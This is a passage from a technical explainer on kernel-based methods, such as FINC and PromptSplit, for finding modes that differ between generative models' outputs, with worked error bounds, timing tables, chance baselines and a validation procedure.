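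FINC also scores new samples faster. It uses only the r frequencies and the eigenvector, while KEN has to compute the new sample's similarity to every sample in both sets.

Zhang and colleagues timed both methods on ImageNet with r = 2,000. The times are in seconds.

| Samples per set | KEN with Cholesky, CPU | FINC, CPU | KEN with Cholesky, GPU | FINC, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 13.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
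| 5,000 | 61.7 | 62.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 266 | 125.5 | 16.7 | 3.1 |
| 50,000 | 10,934 | 617.6 | out of memory | 15.0 |
| 250,000 | out of memory | 3,090 | out of memory | 74.3 |

FINC's running time grows almost in proportion to the sample size. Below about 5,000 samples per set, it is little or no faster than the exact method, which is then the better choice because it has no approximation error.

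### What FINC found

Zhang and colleagues first tried FINC on a problem with a known answer. They split the MNIST digits into two halves and left one half grey as the reference set. The other half was the candidate set, in which they coloured half of the images, giving each digit its own colour. Each coloured digit then makes up about 5% of the candidate set and none of the reference set, so in the ideal case there are ten positive eigenvalues of 0.05. FINC's top ten modes were the ten coloured digits. The test was easy because the embedding was the raw pixels, which colouring changes a great deal.

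They also repeated KEN's comparison of AFHQ animal faces with ImageNet dogs. With Inception features, FINC and the exact method found nearly identical modes. This is the most direct evidence that the random features preserve the leading eigenvectors.

The main experiments used at least 50,000 images from each of several ImageNet generators, with DINOv2 embeddings. A latent diffusion model (LDM) produced koalas more often than they occur in ImageNet, and a koala mode also appeared when the researchers compared LDM with other generators. This agreement helps show which model is responsible for a difference. With η = 5 and 100,000 images per model, FINC found no mode that the generator DiT-XL produced five times as often as LDM.

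FINC's modes on ImageNet also looked more coherent than KEN's, some of which mixed several kinds of image. However, FINC used 50,000 images per set, while KEN used only 10,000, the most that would fit in GPU memory, so sample size may explain the difference.

The text-to-image model GigaGAN, given captions from the MS-COCO collection, produced too many bathrooms and too few zebras, giraffes and trains. The two sets being compared can also come from the same model. Zhang and colleagues ranked each model's images by CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. The high-scoring modes included zebras, cats and dogs, and the low-scoring modes included buses and electronic devices.

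Some of the reported modes are very small. With η = 5, for example, one novel mode of StyleGAN-XL had a frequency of about 0.00013, compared with 0.000025 in the reference generator. With 50,000 samples per set, that is about six or seven images against one.

### How accurate the approximation is

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the eigenvalues λ̃ᵢ from FINC and the exact eigenvalues λᵢ satisfy

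√Σ(λ̃ᵢ − λᵢ)² ≤ ε, where ε = (2(1 + η))^(3/2) · (log((n + m)/δ)/r)^(1/4)

The number of samples appears only inside a logarithm, so in theory r can stay almost the same as the sets grow. But the bound is far too loose to use. For the paper's setting of r = 2,000, with η = 1, 50,000 samples per set and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 8 and the second is 0.29, so ε is about 2.3. At η = 1, every eigenvalue lies between −1 and 1, so a bound of 2.3 excludes no possible value. At η = 10, ε is about 30. Because ε shrinks only with the fourth root of r, reducing it to 0.1 at η = 1 would take about 590 million frequencies, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 6 trillion.

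Much of the slack comes from one step in the proof. The KEN matrix M is not symmetric, so the standard limits on how far eigenvalues can move do not apply to it. Zhang and colleagues therefore work with the square root of the symmetric matrix J. Sutherland and Schneider's variance formula gives a typical error in J of at most 0.032 in this setting, measured as the square root of the sum of the error's squared entries. The proof bounds the error in the square root of J by the square root of the error in J, which turns 0.032 into 0.18, and then multiplies by 4.

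FKEA uses a single symmetric matrix, so its bound, √(8 log(n/2δ)/r), has a square root instead of a fourth root. With r = 4,000 frequencies, n = 50,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.16, which is much better but still larger than the eigenvalue of any mode that makes up less than 16% of the data.

The actual errors can be far smaller. In the five-mode example, the feature vectors of two different modes should be perpendicular, but with 2,000 frequencies their inner product is typically about 0.016. With the generator as the candidate set and η = 1, this changes the eigenvalues of B and E from 0.05 each to about 0.0508 and 0.0492. A's eigenvalue of 0.10 changes by less than 0.0001. Real data have many more modes and much more overlap, so this example is close to the best case.

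The practical support for FINC comes from tests by Zhang and colleagues, who tried r = 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 and report that 2,000 consistently kept the estimated approximation error below 1%. They do not define this error. A relative error this small would be harmless, but an absolute error of 0.01 in each eigenvalue would be as large as the whole eigenvalue of a mode with a frequency of 1%.

Users can estimate the error for their own data. Yao, Erichson and Lopes (2023), in *Error Estimation for Random Fourier Features*, propose a bootstrap, which treats the r frequencies as a sample and resamples them:

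1. Draw r frequencies from the original r with replacement, so that some occur several times and others not at all.
2. Recompute the quantity of interest, such as an eigenvalue, and record how much it changes.
3. Repeat this about 50 times and take a high percentile of the changes, such as the 90th, as the error estimate.

FINC can do this without going back to the samples. If frequency i occurs wᵢ times in a resample, multiplying its two rows and two columns in Λ̃ by √wᵢ gives a matrix with the eigenvalues for that resample. Each repetition then requires one decomposition of a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix. Yao and colleagues also use a small preliminary run to predict how many frequencies are needed for a given accuracy. Their proof covers the error of the kernel matrix, not the eigenvalues of a covariance difference, so it is worth checking the estimate by running FINC again with new frequencies.

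### PromptSplit: comparing models prompt by prompt

FINC compares sets of outputs and ignores the prompts that produced them. Suppose two models each receive the prompts "a cat" and "a dog" equally often. The first generates the animal named in the prompt, and the second always generates the other one. Both sets of images are half cats and half dogs, so every eigenvalue of the covariance difference is 0, even though the models generate different animals for every prompt.

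PromptSplit, published by Lotfian and colleagues in 2026, solves this by comparing prompt-output pairs. It multiplies a kernel for prompts by a kernel for outputs:

k((t, x), (t′, x′)) = k_T(t, t′) · k_X(x, x′)

Two pairs are similar only if both their prompts and their outputs are similar. In the example, a cat drawn for "a cat" and a cat drawn for "a dog" now belong to different modes. At η = 1, the covariance difference has two eigenvalues of 0.5 and two of −0.5.

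The feature vector for this kernel contains every product of a prompt feature and an output feature. Even with the plain inner product as the kernel, two 512-dimensional CLIP embeddings give 262,144 products, too many for a direct decomposition. As in KEN, the solution is a matrix with one row per sample. Let K_TT and K_XX hold the kernel values for the prompts and outputs of the candidate set, K_T′T′ and K_YY those of the reference set, and K_TT′ and K_XY the values between the two sets. With ∘ for multiplication entry by entry, define

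G_XX = (1/n) K_TT ∘ K_XX
G_XY = (1/√(nm)) K_TT′ ∘ K_XY
G_YY = (1/m) K_T′T′ ∘ K_YY

Then the block matrix

[G_XX G_XY; −η·G_XYᵀ −η·G_YY]

has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the difference between the two joint covariances. For each positive eigenvalue, the highest-scoring pairs show both the kind of prompt and the candidate model's typical response to it.

For large samples, Lotfian and colleagues again use random features. Each pair of features, cos(ω_Tᵀt + ω_Xᵀx) and sin(ω_Tᵀt + ω_Xᵀx), uses a random prompt frequency ω_T and a random output frequency ω_X. The product of two Gaussian kernels with bandwidths σ_T and σ_X is a Gaussian kernel on the joined vector (t/σ_T, x/σ_X), so this version of PromptSplit amounts to running FINC on joined prompts and outputs.

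Like any comparison of prompted models, PromptSplit needs the same distribution of prompts in both sets. If beach prompts made up 30% of the candidate list and 10% of the reference list, two identical models could still produce an eigenvalue of 0.20 for beaches at η = 1.

An eigenvalue also depends on how common a prompt is. If a prompt makes up 5% of the list, its eigenvalues cannot exceed 0.05, even if the models' responses to it are completely different. A large eigenvalue requires the candidate model's responses to resemble one another.

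### What PromptSplit found

In a test with a known answer, Lotfian and colleagues used 20 prompts, one for each digit in grey and one for each in colour, with 1,000 images per prompt. They gave the candidate set grey images for the colour prompts from 5 to 9, and the reference set coloured images for the grey prompts from 0 to 4. These ten altered prompts should ideally each have a positive eigenvalue of 0.05, and the other ten should have none. The ten leading modes corresponded to the altered prompts.

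In a similar test with text, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 the same questions twice, restricting its answers differently each time for two of three topics. PromptSplit found two dominant modes, which matched the two altered topics. In one, the candidate answers favoured horror films, while the reference answers favoured action films. These tests involve large, deliberate changes, so they do not show how small a difference the method can find.

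The researchers also compared two text-to-image models, PixArt-Σ and SDXL, on portraits of people in nine occupations. The models' portraits of nurses differed most, with an eigenvalue of 0.065, compared with only 0.016 for judges. Their portraits of carpenters (0.030) and teachers (0.024) differed in the age or gender of the people shown. If the nine occupations were equally common, each eigenvalue could be at most 0.111, so the nurse mode would have reached 59% of its maximum and the judge mode 14%.

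Lotfian and colleagues compared how the language models Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 answered 20,000 questions from the NQ-Open dataset, with Qwen 3 as the candidate. Two of the leading modes were questions about actors and questions about US presidents. In the four examples shown for the actor mode, Qwen 3 answered "Morgan Freeman" every time, including when asked who played Kelly in *Saved by the Bell*. Gemma 3 gave four different names, also all wrong. PromptSplit detects disagreement whether or not either model is correct, and it found this mode because Qwen 3's repeated answer forms a tight cluster. When the researchers instead compared Llama 3.2 with the dataset's own answers, the leading modes did point to mistakes, such as wrong release dates for phones and tablets.

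The running times, in seconds on one GPU, show the same pattern as for FINC:

| Pairs per model | Exact kernel method | r = 1,000 | r = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 88 |
| 5,000 | 112 | 5.4 | 163 |
| 10,000 | 903 | 7.8 | 158 |
| 30,000 | – | 17.8 | 207 |

At r = 3,000, the setting for most of the experiments, the random features become faster than the exact method somewhere between 5,000 and 10,000 pairs.

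The accuracy guarantee has the same weakness as FINC's. The abstract of the first version states that the error shrinks as 1/r², but the theorem in the same paper gives a bound that shrinks only as 1/√r:

√((8 + 8η²)/r) · (1 + √(2 log(1/δ)))

The abstract for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, also by Lotfian and colleagues, drops the 1/r² claim and refers only to "a controlled approximation". At r = 3,000, 1/r² is about 0.0000001, while the theorem's bound with η = 1 and δ = 0.05 is 0.25. That bound is about four times the largest eigenvalue in the occupation experiment and 16 times the smallest reported. Lowering it to 0.016 would take about 760,000 random features. The proof also applies an inequality for symmetric matrices to a block matrix that is not symmetric, because its off-diagonal blocks have opposite signs. As written, the proof therefore does not establish even the bound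 of 0.25.

As with FINC, varying r gives the better evidence. On 30,000 pairs from SDXL and PixArt-Σ, Lotfian and colleagues found the main modes with r = 800, but the eigenvalues were too small and the minor modes were noisy. The order of the modes settled between r = 1,500 and r = 2,000, and the top modes at r = 3,000 were almost identical to those at r = 5,000. Similarly, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs were enough to find the dominant disagreements, and the ranking stabilised at about 30,000 pairs.

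## Checking whether a reported mode is real

An eigendecomposition returns a list of modes even when both sets come from the same distribution. Some of the listed modes may be chance differences, shifted versions of a shared mode or mixtures of several modes. Someone who sees only the highest-scoring images can also mislabel a real mode.

### Eigenvalues that arise by chance

Suppose a distribution has 100 equally common modes, all perfectly tight and separate, and an analyst draws two sets of 1,000 samples from it. At η = 1, each mode's eigenvalue is the difference between its shares of the two sets. The true difference is 0, but the measured one has a standard deviation of

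√(2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0045

The largest of 100 such differences is typically about 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.011. If a generator never produces a mode that has a frequency of 1%, the eigenvalue for that mode is about 0.010, so the omission cannot be distinguished from chance at this sample size.

KEN is biased upwards because it adds the positive differences and ignores the negative ones. In this example, neither set has a novel mode, yet the positive eigenvalues sum to about 0.18 and KEN is about 0.64 nats. That is higher than the ideal KEN of the faulty generator in the five-mode example, which is 0.208.

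| Samples per set | Standard deviation of an eigenvalue | Typical largest eigenvalue | S | KEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0045 | 0.011 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0035 | 0.056 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.00045 | 0.0011 | 0.018 | 0.06 |

For k equally common modes and n samples per set, the chance value of S is about √(k/(πn)), so it grows with the number of modes. With 1,000 modes, KEN is still about 0.47 by chance at 50,000 samples per set. Identical Gaussian mixtures scored close to 0 in the original tests of KEN, but they had only a few modes.

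Diversity scores have the opposite bias. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) proves that the expected logarithm of the Vendi score never falls as the sample grows. The proof takes a set of n + 1 samples and leaves out one sample at a time. The kernel covariances of the smaller sets average exactly to the covariance of the full set. Entropy is concave, so the full set's entropy is at least the average entropy of the smaller sets. The sum S is convex, so the same argument shows that its expected value never rises as both sets grow.

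With k modes and n samples, entropy estimated from ordinary frequencies falls short by about (k − 1)/(2n), according to a classical formula. For 100 modes and 1,000 samples, the shortfall is about 0.05 nats, so 100 equally common modes would look like about 95. The shortfall can be much larger for real images. Farnia and colleagues measured Vendi scores with a Gaussian kernel on ImageNet and two other image collections. The scores were still rising at 20,000 samples, the most the team could process exactly.

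The kernel and the score both affect how quickly the bias disappears. In *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, Ospanov and Farnia (2024) found that the Vendi score of ImageNet nearly converged by 5,000 samples with a cosine kernel on 768-dimensional DINOv2 embeddings. The Rényi kernel entropy, which gives rare modes less weight, converged before 10,000 samples with both cosine and Gaussian kernels. They also propose a truncated Vendi score, which keeps only the t largest eigenvalues and divides the sum of the others equally among them. The number of samples it needs grows only in proportion to t.

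Ospanov and Farnia also prove a limit on the error in the eigenvalues. With probability at least 1 − δ, the square root of the sum of squared errors in one set's sorted eigenvalues is at most √(32 log(2/δ)/n). For 1,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.34, about ten times the typical error in the 100-mode example. This is too loose to show whether a particular small eigenvalue is real.

### Measuring the chance level

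An analyst can measure the chance level by comparing two sets of real data with the same embedding, bandwidth and threshold as in the main comparison. An analyst with only one real set can split it in half, but the main comparison must then use sets of the same size as the halves. Any report of the generator's KEN score should also include the score between the real sets.

A permutation test gives a threshold for individual eigenvalues. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) describes the general method, which works for any statistic computed from two samples. If the statistic is the largest positive eigenvalue, the threshold is the 95th percentile of its values across shuffles of the sample labels. Because the test recomputes the largest eigenvalue after every shuffle, the threshold already accounts for the number of modes.

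*Testing equality between several populations covariance operators* (2014) reports simulations of a related permutation test, which compares whole covariances instead of single eigenvalues. The test wrongly rejected equality in 4.0% to 5.5% of cases, close to the intended 5%. A bootstrap version detected real differences better in large samples, but the permutation version had some advantage with 50 samples per group.

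In the 100-mode example, the threshold is about 0.015 with 1,000 samples per set, and a missing 1% mode would exceed it less than a tenth of the time. With 10,000 samples per set, the threshold falls to about 0.005, and the missing mode would almost always exceed it.

The threshold has two weaknesses:

- Common modes can hide rare ones. With 1,000 samples per set, a mode that makes up 40% of both sets has a chance eigenvalue of about ±0.022, so the threshold may be far above the eigenvalue of a rare mode that is completely missing.
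- Shuffling tests whether the two distributions are equal, not whether a mode is more than η times as frequent in one as in the other. At η = 5, a mode that is really four times as frequent could pass.

Counting samples mode by mode on held-out data avoids both problems.

Zhang and colleagues report additional FINC experiments on videos, text-to-image models, embeddings and bandwidths, but no split-half baseline or permutation threshold. At their speed of 15 seconds for 50,000 samples per set, computing a permutation threshold from 199 shuffles would take only about 50 minutes on a GPU.

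### A shifted mode that looks like two

A difference can be real without being a new or missing mode. If a shared mode with frequency p has the feature vector u in the generated set and v in the real set, then at η = 1 it contributes

p(uuᵀ − vvᵀ)

to the covariance difference. At most two eigenvalues of this matrix are non-zero. They sum to 0, and their squares sum to p²(2 − 2c²), where c = ⟨u, v⟩, so they are the ±p√(1 − c²) given earlier for a shifted mode. With p = 0.20 and c = 0.9, they are ±0.087, enough to list the spaniels with slightly smooth fur as a novel mode and the real spaniels as a missing one.

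Raising the frequency threshold η does not solve this, because part of u is perpendicular to v and does not cancel however heavily the analyst weights the real spaniels. The positive eigenvalue is still 0.041 at η = 10, and it never falls below p(1 − c²) = 0.038.

The problem is visible in the sample scores. In this example, the generated spaniels score 0.85 on the positive eigenvector and the real ones 0.53. If the mode were new and well separated, all the real samples would score close to 0. An analyst should display the highest-scoring samples from both sets for each positive eigenvector and compare them with those for the negative eigenvectors. If a novel mode and a missing mode show the same subject in two styles, they are probably one shifted mode.

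Another check is to widen the bandwidth. Doubling σ raises c from 0.9 to 0.974 and lowers the eigenvalue from 0.087 to 0.045, while a new mode far from everything else would keep nearly all of its eigenvalue. But a wider kernel may merge separate modes, so this check cannot replace looking at the samples.

### Eigenvectors that mix modes

In the five-mode example, the real data has two missing modes, C and D, with eigenvalues of 0.10 each at η = 1. Any two perpendicular directions in the plane of e_C and e_D are equally valid eigenvectors. The software may return

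(e_C + e_D)/√2 and (e_C − e_D)/√2

Every sample of C or D then scores 0.71 on the first eigenvector, so the panel of its highest-scoring images shows a mixture of the two. On the second eigenvector, samples of C score 0.71 and samples of D score −0.71, so the panel of highest-scoring images shows only C. The analyst might report one confusing mode and one clear mode, and never identify D.

Eigenvectors can mix two modes even when their eigenvalues differ. If C and D have a similarity of only 0.05, the eigenvalues become 0.105 and 0.095, but each eigenvector still mixes the two modes equally.

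The remedy is to group eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues and cluster the samples by their scores on the whole group. Here, samples from C are at (0.71, 0.71), samples from D are at (0.71, −0.71), and all others are at (0, 0). A standard algorithm such as k-means easily separates these three clusters. Choosing a different pair of eigenvectors only rotates or reflects the points, so the clusters stay the same. As a rule of thumb, eigenvalues belong in one group if the gaps between them are no larger than their variation between repeated samples. Raising η to 1.5 would also separate C and D, because it breaks the tie between them.

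### Names that do not fit

A panel of 25 images shows only the samples closest to an eigenvector. If all 25 show dogs in snow, the mode might be dogs in snow, but it might also be huskies or snowy landscapes in general. The analyst has to test the name separately from the mode, which takes two counts on held-out data:

- To test the mode, fix a score cut-off on the training half, then count the held-out samples above it in each set.
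- To test the name, mix random held-out samples from both sets, hide their origin, and ask people to mark every image that fits the name.

Suppose the mode has an eigenvalue of 0.02 at η = 1 and each held-out set has 2,000 images. If "dogs in snow" is the right name for it, the candidate set should contain about 40 more such images than the reference set. Counts of 60 and 20 would support the name (p ≈ 0.00001), but counts of 46 and 40 would not (p ≈ 0.6). With the second pair of counts, the mode might still be real, but "dogs in snow" would be the wrong description.

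For thresholds η above 1, the null hypothesis is that the mode is exactly η times as frequent in the candidate set as in the reference set. If the held-out sets are the same size, each image of the mode comes from the candidate set with probability η/(1 + η) under this hypothesis. Suppose η is 5 and the analyst counts seven images of a mode in the candidate set and one in the reference set. If the mode were exactly five times as frequent in the candidate set, at least seven of the eight images would come from that set about 60% of the time. These counts therefore give no real evidence that the ratio exceeds 5.

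A classifier can replace the human labellers when the sets are large, but it may recognise a type less reliably in generated images than in real ones, which would make the type look under-represented in the generated set. People should therefore check some of the classifier's labels in both sets.

### A validation procedure

These checks depend on one another, so their order matters. Before starting, the analyst sets aside the held-out half of each set.

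1. **Plant a known mode.** Take two sets of real data, remove one type of image from the second, and fill the gap with fresh real images of other types. With the first set as the candidate set, the method should find the removed type with an eigenvalue close to its frequency. Any other mode above the chance threshold is a false alarm. Repeating this with rarer types shows how small a missing mode the method can find.
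2. **Run the real comparison with its chance baseline.** Look at the positive and negative eigenvectors together, and cluster the samples wherever eigenvalues are close.
3. **Vary the bandwidth, the embedding and the random seed.** Match modes between runs by the samples they contain, because their order in the list may change. New seeds should cover both the generator and any random Fourier features.
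4. **Write down the modes to test.** Give each one a name and a score cut-off before opening the held-out data.
5. **Count on the held-out data,** both by score and by name.
6. **Correct for the number of modes tested.** With ten modes and two counts for each, there are 20 tests, so a p-value of 0.00001 becomes 0.0002.

The planted mode should be about as subtle as the differences the analyst hopes to find. The coloured digits used to test FINC were easy to detect in pixel space. Zhang and colleagues also compared two video collections, Kinetics-400 and UCF101, whose lists of human actions are known. None of the nine leading novel modes in Kinetics-400 was an action in UCF101's list. This is evidence that the leading modes are real, but it does not show how many others FINC missed.

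Zhang and colleagues' results also show what to expect from step 3. When they changed the embedding network for images from GigaGAN, the two leading novel modes stayed the same but the third changed. When they raised the bandwidth σ from 5 to 25, broader, more varied modes replaced specific modes of similar images. A mode that disappears at a wider bandwidth may therefore have merged with its neighbours. If a mode appears with only one seed, it is probably noise.

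### Tools that describe differences in words

Several tools look for differences between image sets and describe them in words. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) calls this task set difference captioning and defines it as finding a description that is true more often in one set than in the other. Its method, VisDiff, uses a language model to propose differences from image captions, then ranks them with CLIP. Its benchmark, VisDiffBench, contains 187 pairs of sets with known differences.

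CompCon, the evolutionary search from *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text to Image Models*, also looks for the prompts that cause a difference. It works as follows:

1. Give both models the same prompts and arrange their images in a grid, with one model in each row.
2. Ask a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, to list attributes that are more common in the first row.
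3. Use CLIP to score each attribute by the share of prompts for which the first model's images match it clearly better than the second's.
4. Ask a language model what the prompts that trigger the attribute have in common.
5. Generate new prompts from this description, check how many trigger the attribute, and refine the description.

Dunlap and colleagues tested their method, CompCon, on 60 planted differences. For each one, they wrote 50 prompts on a theme, such as peaceful scenes, and made a second version of each prompt that added an attribute, such as neon colours. The same image generator produced the images for both versions. They also included 200 unrelated prompts whose images differed only in the random seed. A language model scored each of CompCon's answers as 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 otherwise. Its scores agreed with human scores about as well as people agreed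 with one another.

| Method | Attribute, top answer | Attribute, top five | Prompt description, top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCon | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| VisDiff | 0.47 | 0.62 | – |
| Word frequencies in captions | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Language model with captions only | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

Methods that relied on captions often missed fine details. In one example where the planted attribute was venetian blinds, CompCon returned "striped window blinds" and VisDiff returned "wooden floor". CompCon's attribute search costs about $0.50 per comparison with GPT-4o, plus about $0.02 for each round of refinement.

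*CCDiff* (Bisht, Li and colleagues, ICML 2026) doesn't use language models during its search. It starts with a pool of possible concepts from a vocabulary or a small captioning model. Canonical correlation analysis normally finds the directions in which two datasets are most strongly correlated, but CCDiff uses it to find weakly correlated directions, which correspond to differences between the sets. It then ranks concepts by this measure and by how well they represent their own set. Bisht and colleagues report that CCDiff matches or exceeds earlier methods based on language models on VisDiffBench and other collections, including chest X-rays. It is also more than twice as fast and uses no language-model tokens. CompCon was scored on a different benchmark, so the accuracy of the two methods can't be compared directly.

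Accuracy depends heavily on the images. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) reports that VisDiff succeeds on 99% of the easy pairs in VisDiffBench, counting a success if any of five answers is correct. *RadDiff* (2026), which adapts the approach to radiology, reports 47% accuracy on 57 expert-checked pairs of X-ray sets.

These tools are more useful for naming modes than for finding rare ones. CompCon examines 50 prompts when it looks for attributes, and if one prompt in a thousand triggers a difference, there is only a 5% chance that any of the 50 will. A kernel method can first find the rare mode in a large sample. The analyst can then give a captioning tool the mode's highest-scoring images as one set and ordinary reference images as the other, and test the names it suggests on held-out data. VisDiff and CompCon both use CLIP to rank their answers, so their agreement with a kernel method is stronger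 evidence if the kernel uses a different embedding.

### Novelty, quality and copying

A mode can pass every check and still be a fault in the generator. If 5% of a generator's images are the same grey smear, they form a tight new mode with an eigenvalue of 0.05, like mode E in the five-mode example. Neither the eigenvalue nor KEN measures image quality. Stein and colleagues treat realism, diversity and memorisation as separate questions. A novel mode needs a separate check for realism, such as ratings from people who do not know which images are generated.

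A novel mode may also consist of copies of the training data. If the reference set is another generator's output, or real data from outside the training set, it may lack a type of image that the first generator has memorised. Using the training set as the reference does not rule out copying either. Suppose a generator reproduces one distinctive ImageNet photograph 500 times in 50,000 samples. The photograph makes up 1% of the candidate set but less than one millionth of the 1.4 million training images, so it counts as a novel mode with an eigenvalue of about 0.01, even at η = 1,000.

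Zhang and colleagues used FINC to look for the types of image that generators copy most. They scored each generated image for memorisation, compared the highest-scoring fifth with the lowest-scoring fifth, and displayed the most similar training images next to the leading modes. Even a generator that copies nothing has a highest-scoring fifth, so a mode found this way is only a candidate for copying. Confirming it requires comparing the generated images with their nearest neighbours in the training set.
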